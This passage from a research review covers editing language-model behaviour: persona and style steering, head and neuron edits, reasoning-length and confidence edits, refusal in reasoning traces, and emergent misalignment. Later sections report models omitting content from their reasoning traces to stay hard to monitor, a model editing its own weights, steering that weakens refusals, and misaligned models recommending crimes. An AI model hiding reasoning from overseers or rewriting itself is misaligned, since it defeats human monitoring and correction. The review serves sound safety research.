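A persona vector could help researchers predict such a change, since the component of a model's activations along the vector roughly measures the trait. It can also help them prevent the change through preventative steering, in which they add the vector during training and remove it afterward. Suppose that fitting the training examples requires a shift of 3 units along the hallucination direction. If steering already supplies that shift, there is little need for the weights to change to produce it, and the shift disappears when the steering stops.

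Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 wordings. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Steering the finished model until hallucination returned to its original level cut accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering, applied during training, reduced hallucination by the same amount but left accuracy at 79%. It also preserved the model's MMLU score, while steering the finished model lowered it.

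The method can also change a model that didn't need protection. When Chen and Arditi used it while training on ordinary medical data, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual low levels to about zero. The toy example predicts this. If fitting the data requires no extra hallucination but steering adds 3 units, training tends to cancel them, and the cancellation remains when the steering stops.

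MMLU doesn't measure changes in what a model refuses. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested for such changes in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on examples full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. They then repeated the training with preventative steering at increasing strengths. The table shows the trait scores at the highest strength and the change, from no steering to that strength, in the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled.

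| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Harmful requests fulfilled | Hallucination remaining | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Tang and colleagues only partly suppressed the traits with preventative steering. One likely reason is that they steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. The training data were also designed to produce the traits, unlike a list of true facts.

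The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. They also point out that training on hallucinated answers had badly weakened the models' refusals, so the steering's effect may mostly have been to prevent that weakening. For sycophancy, safety improved on some tests and worsened on others. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, fulfilled 59% of unsafe requests on a second test, up from 42%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength increased, so they could not have been used to detect these changes in safety.

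### A lasting edit for eight styles

Persona vectors change activations, but a developer who releases a model may want the new tone in the weights. Xu and Sheng built eight styles into Llama-3-8B's weights by rescaling the part of every layer's output that lies along a style direction. The styles were happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of quality, out of 10, and adherence, the share of replies that matched the style.

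| Method | Quality | Style adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.89 | 0 |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 0.99 |
| DPO training | 7.71 | 0.82 |
| Weight edit | 7.13 | 0.95 |
| Weight edit, then DPO training | 7.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixed styles, system prompt | 7.55 | 0.75 |
| Mixed styles, weight edit (pessimistic and poetic) | 7.36 | 0.95 |
| Mixed styles, weight edit (emoji and poetic) | 7.12 | 0.92 |

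In Xu and Sheng's table, a system prompt did better than the edit on both quality and style adherence for single styles. For mixed styles, the edit did better on adherence but not on quality. These results contradict their claim that the edit matches system prompts on quality and achieves "substantially higher style adherence".

The edit is still useful in some situations because it takes up no room in the prompt and is harder for a user to override than an instruction. Following it with DPO training gave the best quality, but this requires 10,000 training examples per style, which removes the advantage of editing without training.

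The quality score partly reflects adherence to the style, because the judge's instructions list adherence among the things to rate. This may be why a slightly weaker edit scored much lower on both measures, with a quality of 5.23 and an adherence of 0.45. The result also shows how sensitive the method is to the strength of the edit. The weaker edit doubled each layer's output along the style direction, while the successful ones multiplied it by 2.1 to 2.4.

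The edited models lost about one point or less on six standard tests, but they lost more on TruthfulQA, where Llama-3-8B fell from 59.1% to 55.6% and Qwen2.5-7B fell by a similar amount. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edited models are a little more likely to make confident but unsupported claims. A developer who makes a chatbot more cheerful should therefore check whether it has become less accurate.

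The method could not produce complex characters. An edit meant to make the model act as a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids gave inconsistent replies that lacked the expertise a prompt could draw out. The new style also disappeared whenever the model refused a harmful request, and the reply became a short stock apology. Xu and Sheng suspect that the refusal direction overwhelms the style direction. If so, the repaired chatbot would lose its warmth when it had to turn a customer down, which is when warmth matters most.

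### Three heads in one layer

The best evidence that tone can be localized is *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), a study of six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and chronically helpless.

The researchers extracted persona vectors from the input and output of every attention block and MLP, and compared their directions. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention block (at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant. Steering that block's output strongly affected the persona, while steering an MLP's output had little effect.

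They then divided the credit among the block's attention heads. If cᵢ is head i's contribution to the block's persona vector c, its score is:

sᵢ = cᵢ · c

The contributions add up to c, so the scores add up to the squared length of c. For example, if three heads contribute (2, 1), (1.5, −1) and (0.5, 0), then c is (4, 0) and the scores are 8, 6 and 2, which add up to 16. In each real model, the same three heads had the top scores for all six personas.

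Steering only those three heads did less damage to the text than the usual method of steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues measured how strong a trait each method could produce while a judge still rated the text at least 80 out of 100 for coherence. For humor in Qwen, steering the three heads reached an average trait score of 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. They compared five places to steer under 12 conditions per model, adding and suppressing each persona. The three heads gave the best result in 11 conditions in Qwen and nine in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were attempts to make the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

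When the system prompt told Qwen to adopt a persona, silencing the high-scoring heads sharply reduced that persona, while silencing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Because steering these heads produces a trait and silencing them weakens it, the evidence that they contribute to the trait is much stronger than a successful edit alone would provide.

But the removal test covered heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, so it doesn't show that Qwen depends on three heads in a single layer. Izawa and colleagues also didn't search for the best possible edit at randomly chosen heads. When Wang and Veitch made that comparison in their study of truthfulness, the selected heads no longer had an advantage.

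The heads may also just carry a persona instruction from the prompt to the reply, rather than produce personality themselves. The prompt included such an instruction in both the extraction and the removal test. Steering the heads did produce a persona without an instruction, so later layers clearly respond to their output. But if training has made a chatbot curt, its curtness might not depend on these heads. Silencing them in such a chatbot, with no instruction about tone in the prompt, would test this.

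In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, similar heads appeared in several layers. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to spread such functions out, though these two also differ from the smaller models in architecture. Either way, a developer can't assume that a larger model's tone depends on only three heads.

All of these edits are steering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer could try to make the change permanent by rescaling the heads' output matrices. Sun and colleagues' weight edit similarly gives each head its own strength. Izawa and colleagues didn't test this, and rescaling might do little if the heads' ordinary outputs have almost no component along the persona direction.

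Their work also shows that standard tests can be misleading. As steering in Qwen grew stronger, MMLU scores changed by less than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even after the text had become incoherent. Answering a multiple-choice question takes much less sustained writing than giving a coherent reply. Scores on an instruction-following test did fall, but only after coherence had fallen.

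### Neurons for personality and literary style

Individual neurons might seem a more precise target than heads. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, looked for MLP neurons linked to each of the Big Five traits by comparing activations on 1,000 pairs of texts high and low in the trait. They measured the difference for each neuron with Cohen's d:

d = (mean on high-trait texts − mean on low-trait texts) / standard deviation

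DPN-LE selects neurons with a d above 0.8 or below −0.8 whose raw difference is also among the largest 0.5%. In Llama-3-8B, this selected about 70 neurons in each of 20 layers. DPN-LE raises or lowers those neurons' activations by a fixed amount while the model runs, so it is also a form of steering.

The researchers chose the 0.5% cutoff, so it doesn't show that personality is confined to so few neurons. In layer 12, between 21% and 41% of the neurons passed the test on d alone, depending on the trait. The evidence is consistent with a difference spread across many neurons, and an edit can use the ones where it is strongest.

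An earlier method, NPTI, changes about 20,000 neurons per trait. The table compares it with DPN-LE and two kinds of prompt on PersonalityBench, where a judge model rates each reply from 1 to 10.

| Method | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | 8.69 | 9.83 |
| Descriptive prompt | 9.35 | 9.90 |
| NPTI | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| DPN-LE | 9.11 | 9.08 |

The descriptive prompt, a short personality profile written by ChatGPT, beat DPN-LE on both measures. In Qwen2.5-7B, DPN-LE had a higher trait score (8.89) than either prompt (8.44 and 8.19). Scores this close to the top of the scale make good methods hard to tell apart. Feng and colleagues report 9.60 on the same benchmark for steering with persona vectors and 9.61 for fine-tuning.

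DPN-LE also made Llama worse at math. The unedited model solved 75.4% of the problems in GSM8K. Its score fell by an average of 10.3 points when the edit strengthened a trait and 5.1 when it weakened one. Raising neuroticism caused the largest drop, 18.8 points. NPTI lowered the score much more, by an average of 16.0 and 40.8 points respectively, so selecting fewer neurons seems to help with math. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, DPN-LE did slightly more damage than NPTI.

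Zheng and colleagues measured these losses at a strength of 0.8, which gave an average trait score of only 8.02 in a separate test. That is well below the 9.11 in the main comparison, and below the score for the one-line prompt. An edit strong enough to reach 9.11 may therefore harm math performance more than they measured.

Neurons that respond to a style don't necessarily produce it. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" and on an imitation by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 responded differently to the two texts. Removing 50 of the most distinctive ones raised a score for literary style from 0.793 to 0.997, although it should have made the model's writing less like Melville's if those neurons produced his style.

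A neuron that responds to short words, for example, might help the model predict something other than another short word. Its activity would then indicate Melville's style in the text the model reads, but would not cause the model to write in that style.

This experiment is weak evidence, however. It used one story and three prompts, and it measured style by surface features such as word length and commas. Removing a single neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, while removing ten raised it. Amplifying the neurons also moved the writing toward Melville's, with shorter words and longer sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they hinder his style. The paper gives two different values for the largest effect size, 1.4 in the text and 3.12 in a table. Enkhbayar's general warning is still sound, and it applies to DPN-LE, which chose its neurons by a similar correlation. DPN-LE's success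 shows that changing the neurons together affects personality, but not that each one normally helps to produce it.

### Do human readers notice?

Nearly all of these results depend on a model's judgment of tone. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) instead collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 native English speakers, who judged how strongly a text expressed an emotion and how easy it was to understand.

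To build each emotion's vector, the researchers averaged a Llama-3-8B variant's activations on Reddit comments expressing that emotion, then subtracted the average for the other categories. They added the vector at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. At around 0.15, readers reliably noticed more of the intended emotion and could still follow the text.

The effect of steering strength on ratings varied greatly between emotions. Diallo and colleagues report it as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that steering strength accounts for after other measured sources are excluded. It was 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, but only 0.042 for surprise. The dataset had 5,839 comments expressing surprise and fewer than 900 for each of the other two, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the weak effect on surprise. Surprise may depend more on what happens in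 a text than on its tone.

Human and automatic ratings of quality agreed well on average, with a correlation of 0.776, which gives some support to studies that rely on model judges. But the correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985, so a judge that works for one emotion may be nearly useless for another. The study covered strong, basic emotions, which are probably easier to recognize than a slightly warmer tone in a message about a lost parcel. The developer of the curt chatbot should therefore have people read at least some of the edited replies.

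### Imitating one author

Prompts work well for styles that have a name, such as "poetic" or "friendly". An individual author's style is harder to put into words, so a developer may have only examples to work from. In October 2026, Popp, Liu and colleagues compared ways to make Qwen3-4B write a scientific abstract in a given author's style, using three of that author's abstracts as examples (*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*).

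For manual steering, the researchers had the model write a neutral version of each example abstract, then subtracted its activations on that version from its activations on the original. Both versions describe the same paper, so most of the topic should cancel out. The researchers also trained one network to predict a steering vector from the three examples, and another to predict a LoRA adapter, whose effect can vary from token to token.

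A classifier predicted each generated abstract's author, and a judge model compared the abstract with the author's real one for the same paper. The table shows the results for authors in the training data and authors outside it.

| Method | Known authors: identified | Known authors: preferred to the real abstract | New authors: identified | New authors: preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
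| No examples | 31.0% | 97.9% | 22.9% | 97.4% |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| Manual steering | 34.5% | 94.3% | 26.2% | 95.1% |
| Predicted steering vector | 35.0% | 89.6% | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| Predicted adapter | 36.5% | 91.3% | 31.4% | 95.5% |
| Fine-tuning, with examples in the prompt | 49.8% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| Real abstracts | 53.2% | – | 41.5% | – |

Prompting did worst here, the reverse of Xu and Sheng's result for single styles. Putting examples in the prompt made the abstracts less identifiable as the author's than giving the model no information about the author. Fine-tuning imitated authors best but produced repetitive text that the judge usually rejected. The predicted adapter improved style modestly and lost much less quality than fine-tuning.

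The absolute numbers should be interpreted cautiously because the classifier also relies on topic. It identified 31.0% of the known authors from abstracts written with no information about their style. The judge also seems to favor model-written text, since it preferred nearly all the neutral abstracts to the real ones. Some gaps are tiny, such as the difference of one abstract out of 203 between manual and predicted steering.

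The two kinds of steering vector worked about equally well but pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosines between −0.03 and −0.05. So more than one direction can change a model's style in this task. Popp and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't judge a steering vector by its similarity to another one that works.

The best layers also depended on the method. Manual steering worked at layers 18 to 20, but when the researchers applied it to all 36 layers, the share of authors identified fell to 2.5%. The predicted vectors reached 35.0% across all 36, probably because training had adjusted their strength at each layer. A narrow range of effective layers may result from how a vector was made, so it doesn't necessarily show where the model represents style.

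It's also possible that none of these methods captured individual authors' styles. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that their learned methods may simply have made the abstracts sound more human. They could test this by giving the network examples from the wrong author. If the classifier identified the intended author just as often, the edit would have changed only the model's general tone.

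## Can reasoning style be edited?

Researchers can edit how long an open model reasons, how often it backtracks and how much doubt it expresses. These edits sometimes raise accuracy, but in the case researchers have checked most closely, the edited model was mostly finishing problems it could already solve.

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. Its reasoning style includes the trace's length and how much the model backtracks (drops one approach for another), checks its work and expresses doubt. Everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next, so changing the style can change the answer.

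### ThinkEdit

Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, studied three models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These models sometimes got math problems wrong after very little reasoning. The researchers edited the weights in four steps:

1. They had each model solve 1,000 GSM8K training problems and kept the traces of more than 1,000 tokens and those of fewer than 100.
2. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each group of traces and subtracted the short average from the long one. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction v toward longer reasoning.
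3. They scored every attention head by how strongly it writes in the opposite direction. If c is the head's average output over the short traces, its score is −v·c.
4. They took the 2% of heads with the highest scores and removed the direction from each one's output matrix W:

W′ = W − v vᵀW

This is the formula Xu and Sheng used for style, with the strength set to 1, so the head stops writing along v. The edit also removes anything the head writes toward longer reasoning on other inputs, so the head no longer pushes reasoning length in either direction. In total, the edit changes 0.1% of the model's weights.

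Before any weights were edited, the reasoning-length direction was tested by steering all layers. On 200 GSM8K problems, steering toward longer reasoning raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 10 points and lowered that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 10 points. On 140 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, longer reasoning brought no clear gain. Steering toward shorter reasoning lowered accuracy on both sets.

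The weight edit raised accuracy by an average of 2.43 points across the three models and five sets of problems. Among the shortest 5% of traces, the average gain was 5.44 points. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit on four of the five sets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU elementary math | Hardest MATH problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 90.8% → 93.5% | 95.1% → 96.5% | 90.3% → 91.2% | 91.5% → 91.8% |
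| 8B | 82.3% → 89.0% | 96.0% → 96.1% | 85.5% → 85.9% | 87.3% → 87.6% |
| 1.5B | 79.2% → 83.3% | 68.5% → 86.2% | 75.5% → 74.9% | 82.2% → 82.7% |

Nearly half of the average gain comes from one result, the smallest model's 17.7-point improvement on elementary math. Without it, the average gain would be about 1.3 points. When the researchers read the model's answers, they found that the unedited version sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format and that the edited version followed it more reliably.

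The figure for short traces is also hard to interpret, because the shortest 5% of traces may come from different problems before and after the edit. Short traces weren't always a weakness, since on GSM8K the shortest 5% were more accurate than the average in all three unedited models.

The edit changed length surprisingly little. The shortest 5% of traces on GSM8K grew by about 20 tokens and still averaged fewer than 100. Across all problems, average length rose by about 3.5% in the two larger models and fell by 6.7% in the smallest. The heads may therefore affect something other than length, such as whether the model spells out its steps.

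In the version published in November 2025, Sun and colleagues edited about 4% of heads and 0.2% of weights, and report larger gains of 6.39 points on short traces and 3.34 overall. They chose both cutoffs, so neither percentage measures how many heads control reasoning length.

### A few heads or many neurons?

The same group's later results differ on where reasoning length is controlled. In the Steer2Edit experiments, Sun and colleagues shortened the reasoning traces of two models with a weight edit that can change both attention heads and MLP neurons. At equal accuracy, it reduced length by 12.2% more than the best steering method they tried. Their best edits for shorter reasoning changed MLP neurons across many layers, while those for safety and truthfulness mostly changed a few heads.

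ThinkEdit couldn't have found those neurons because it scored only attention heads. The two methods also had opposite goals, and the parts of a model that cut reasoning short may not be the ones that prolong it. Steer2Edit's evidence has a weakness too, because the researchers chose how widely to spread each edit by searching for the settings that worked best. As Wang and Veitch showed for truthfulness, a successful edit doesn't prove that a behavior is located where the edit was made.

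Sun and colleagues point out that two methods that steer a single layer hardly shortened the traces, as we would expect if length depends on many layers. But those methods steered a third of the way through the network, and later work on confidence showed that steering one place with a different direction can shorten traces considerably.

### Backtracking, doubt and confidence

Length is a crude measure of style, since a long trace might contain careful checking or just repetition. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for activation directions that correspond to separate reasoning habits. They had GPT-4o label the sentences in traces from 500 tasks, averaged the activations around each kind of sentence, and subtracted the overall average.

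Researchers found usable directions for four reasoning habits: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and bringing in outside knowledge. On 50 new tasks, adding a direction generally made the model show more of the habit, and subtracting it made the model show less. Most of the directions were distinct, and all had their strongest effects in the middle layers. The tests measured how much of the text showed each habit, not whether the answers were right.

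Venhoff and colleagues left out two other habits, restating the problem and drawing deductions, which ordinary models do about as much as reasoning models. A model restates the problem only once, at the start, and deduction is so basic that the researchers thought steering it made little sense. These experiments don't show that a model's logic can be edited as easily as its hesitation.

A backtracking direction seems to do more than make words such as "wait" more likely. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction taken from a model before its reasoning training made the trained model backtrack, even though it didn't directly favor backtracking words. Directions from later layers did favor those words but were less effective at causing backtracking.

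The clearest evidence of a cause behind backtracking comes from *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026). They studied three 32-billion-parameter models at the moments when a trace proposes an answer. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed it about five to nine times on average before stopping.

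At each proposal, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ones. Shifting activations along the resulting direction changed the model's stated confidence, as expected, and also the probability that its next word would signal backtracking, such as "wait" or "but". A direction made by comparing final proposals with earlier ones changed backtracking about as effectively but hardly changed stated confidence. So it seems that confidence influences backtracking, but an edit can change backtracking without changing the model's confidence.

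When Cheng and colleagues added confidence from a mid-trace proposal onward, the rest of the trace became 1,323 tokens shorter on average and contained about four fewer proposals. When they subtracted confidence, it became 2,511 tokens longer and contained nearly five more proposals. Accuracy changed little in both cases.

The effect on accuracy depends on when the confidence is added, though. Adding a little from the first token shortened traces by 8% to 20%, but in Olmo 3 32B it lowered accuracy on AIME, a difficult high-school math contest, from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the average loss in accuracy but gave up about half or more of the reduction in length. Adding confidence too early may cause the model to skip necessary backtracking.

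Whether less backtracking is an improvement also depends on the task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that backtracking hurts on factual questions but helps on arithmetic with altered rules. It also found that changing the opening word, such as from "Okay" to "Let", could substantially change the reply's length and accuracy. A developer should therefore compare any edit of reasoning style with simply choosing the first word, which takes much less work.

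### Lasting edits that stop a model from looping

Small reasoning models can get stuck repeating themselves until they run out of room. Qwen3.5-0.8B is an extreme case, reaching its limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems in MATH-500. In 2026, researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit this model's weights directly. It changed 64 columns in each of two MLP output matrices, using the same kind of formula as ThinkEdit but with a factor of 6:

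W′ = W − 6u uᵀW

This multiplies those columns' output along the direction u by −5, reversing and amplifying it. The edit changed only 0.016% of the weights, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 40 points.

Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, asked whether the edit had made the model better at math or had just let it finish. They compared the edited model with the original with reasoning mode switched off, which requires no change to the weights.

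| Setting | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, reasoning on | 7.6% | 13.7% |
| Unedited, reasoning off | 48.6% | 58.1% |
| Edited, reasoning on | 51.7% | 67.6% |

Switching off the reasoning mode recovered 93% of the gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues then sampled the unedited model 32 times per problem on the 426 MATH-500 problems where it had always looped, using eight changes to how it generates text, such as a higher temperature or a forced end to its reasoning. The unedited model solved, at least once, 97.7% of the problems that the edited model answered correctly.

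One sample from the edited model was still right more often than one sample under any of the eight alternatives, by 3 to 9 points depending on the test. On a third set of math questions, switching off the reasoning mode recovered only 56% of the gain. But the evidence for new mathematical ability is weak, and researchers should run this comparison before they credit an edit with improving a model's reasoning.

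Much smaller edits can also stop the loops. In *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026), training 140 weights on the model's own correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4% to 39.0%, with a 4,096-token limit. Larger edits made in the same way barely changed accuracy with the reasoning mode off, so they too added little mathematical ability.

These edits can also add a nearly fixed amount to the residual stream, which a change to W normally can't do. Qwen3.5 has no bias terms, so training concentrated the changes on a few channels whose values are nearly the same at every token. One such channel in layer 2 averages −2.69 with a standard deviation of 0.07. If a channel's value is always close to μ, adding Δ to the column of weights that multiplies it contributes roughly μΔ at every token.

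Syed tested this explanation by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model. With the vectors, the model scored 45.8% on 96 problems, while a model edited only in four of those channels scored 42.7%. The model with the vectors finished somewhat fewer answers. At least part of the edit is therefore a steering vector stored in the weights.

The two successful edits also show that an edit can succeed without revealing much about where a reasoning style is located. GPT-6 Astra edited layers 15 and 19, while the four channels are in the first three layers, and the two edits write in nearly perpendicular directions. With 1,398 weights, carefully chosen positions worked (42.9%) and random ones failed (16.3%). With 139,750 weights, about the size of Astra's edit, the choice hardly mattered, as random positions reached 43.4% and did nearly as well as chosen ones. Syed didn't test random positions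 at any size in between.

The fix for looping carried over from competition problems to grade-school math but not to code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model with the largest of Syed's edits finished its reasoning on 36, compared with 61 for the unedited model. Stopping a model from looping may therefore require different edits for different kinds of tasks.

Researchers can also shorten traces without finding a direction. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, edited larger Qwen3.5 models, in which most layers keep a running memory that fades as the text goes on. One stored number per memory head sets how fast the memory fades. Doubling the rate in every such head shortened reasoning on MATH-500 by 12% to 19% with no detected loss of accuracy. Slowing the fading made traces longer and lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 tests. The edit changes only 288 to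 768 numbers, but they are spread over every memory layer.

A model can make such an edit to itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model removed what it labeled an "excessive reasoning" direction from one of its layers. On the test with the largest net gain of the three, 14 answers went from wrong to right and 4 went from right to wrong. The model had discarded several earlier edits that made things worse.

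### Refusing partway through a trace

In ordinary chat models, the decision to refuse forms at the last tokens before the reply. A reasoning model writes a trace first. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the trace affects that decision. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, they had four models write five traces, and then five replies after each trace.

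The models' replies to the same request varied much less when the reasoning trace was fixed than when it differed. Fixing the trace would not have reduced this variation if the models had decided before they began to reason. Their refusals therefore depend partly on what they happen to write while reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused.

The researchers then took requests for which different traces led to opposite outcomes, and regenerated the rest of the text from successive points in each trace. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences usually determined the outcome, and sometimes the first one alone did. Two openings that meant nearly the same thing could reliably lead to opposite outcomes, and a second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 responded to them in broadly the same way. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained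 it to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually. These results come from 32 requests per model, selected because the trace affected the outcome, so they don't show how often the first sentence determines the outcome across requests in general.

This is compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that the push toward refusal words doesn't jump until just before the answer. The reasoning trace may determine the decision without using refusal words, for example through a remark about who is asking, which the model then turns into a refusal at the end.

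A single direction also accounts for less of refusal in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing one weakened refusals less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and lowered performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. Part of the mechanism is in the text, where a later token can restore what an edit removed from an earlier one. An edit meant only to shorten reasoning could therefore also change what a model refuses. The ThinkEdit evaluation covers only math, so it can't rule this out.

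### Does an edit change the computation or only the text?

When a model works through a long problem, the reasoning trace it writes is part of the computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps before it writes the next token. To build on a result from its last layers, it has to write tokens and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes from this that sufficiently long chains of reasoning must pass through the trace, which serves as a kind of memory, so an edit that removes a needed step from the trace also removes it from the computation.

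But much of a typical trace isn't needed. Mia and Amini cite an analysis which found that 52% to 88% of reasoning tokens come after the answer can already be recovered from the earlier text. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that models mostly repeat the same answer. Cutting these later tokens greatly changes the visible text but has little effect on the result. Cutting earlier ones is riskier, which is probably why adding confidence from the first token lowered Olmo's accuracy on hard problems.

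Cheng and colleagues also compared changing the activations with changing the words. When the model was about to reconsider a proposed answer, they either steered the activations at a single token toward confidence or added a sentence that stated the answer confidently. The added sentence was better at getting the model to stop reasoning. In Olmo, it raised the share of traces that ended soon afterward by 15.9 points, compared with 10.5 for steering. Steering more reliably made the model doubt a final answer. Words and activations evidently affect each other, so an edit rarely changes only the visible text.

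Syed's results support the same conclusion. When the edited model finished a reasoning trace, the unedited model, given the same text, would usually have stopped at the same point. The unedited model seldom reached such a point on its own, so the edit must have changed the reasoning that led up to it, rather than simply making the model more likely to stop at any moment.

Models can also do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down, and changing the trace might not affect that reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that take strong contest students about 40 minutes, without writing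 any working. The best of the earlier models managed problems that take about 6 minutes. Wang and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability grows closely in step with improvements in pretraining.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's earlier article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over their reasoning traces as reassuring. AISI's results show that a model can change what its trace contains while still doing the task. They don't show how often models omit content in ordinary use, because the tested models had explicit instructions to omit something.

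The edits described here were all made to open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which probably depend on written reasoning more than GPT-6 Astra does. If an edit removes backtracking from a stronger model's written reasoning, the model might still reconsider its answer silently. Researchers could test for this with problems that the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning. If accuracy fell after the edit, the backtracking had helped. If accuracy held up, the model either hadn't needed to backtrack or was still doing so silently, and researchers could tell which only by examining its activations.

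## Does a behavioral edit stay within bounds, and does it last?

A small change to a model can affect its behavior far beyond what the developer meant to change. Most of the evidence comes from models that learned a narrow bad habit in training, so it applies only indirectly to an edit that makes a chatbot warmer. Later training can also erase an edit, even when the new data are unrelated to it.

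### No agreed list of neighbors

Researchers can check a fact edit on a list of neighboring facts, but a developer who makes a chatbot warmer has no such list. A warmer model might reasonably explain more, but it certainly shouldn't start agreeing with customers who are wrong. Developers could disagree about many other changes, such as whether the model should apologize more readily.

Ready-made tests are poor at measuring whether a behavioral edit stays within bounds. MMLU scores can hold steady while a model's text becomes incoherent, and a set of harmful requests can't reveal over-refusal. A drop on BehaviorBench may only mean that the model keeps giving the same verdict.

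Rare side effects also take many replies to find. If an edit spoils 1% of replies, a sample of 100 has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no spoiled replies. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 replies. These figures hold only if every prompt is equally likely to trigger the problem, which is false in the best-studied case.

### Training on one bad habit

That case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When they instead presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

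The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Insecure code is one of several kinds of training data that can make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and each kind had this effect. The model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice in the same areas did not cause misalignment. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced the effect, so a model can become broadly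 misaligned without examples of bad conduct to copy.

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then sampled 30 replies to each of eight open-ended questions. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. Between 17% and 35% of replies were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same areas.

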